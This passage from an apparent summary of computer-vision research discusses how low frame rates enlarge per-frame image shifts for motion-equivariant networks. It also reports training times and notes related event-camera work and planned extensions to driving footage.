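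Low frame rates make this worse because the image shifts further between frames. When a camera turns at 30 degrees a second, an image resized to 224 pixels wide shifts by about 3 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second, and about 9 pixels at 10 frames a second. At the lower rate, covering motion in all directions takes 361 channels instead of 49, and covering only horizontal motion takes 19 instead of 7. Training on one processor took 15 hours for the shifting digits and 67 hours for the rotating digits, which Keller blames partly on inefficient code.

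Keller cites a 2019 network by Zhu, Wang and Daniilidis that is equivariant to constant image motion in event-camera recordings, but it processes a whole block of time at once and has no running memory. Lillemark and colleagues propose driving and robotics footage as the next step for their world model, with a stronger decoder and a map that can change size as the camera travels.
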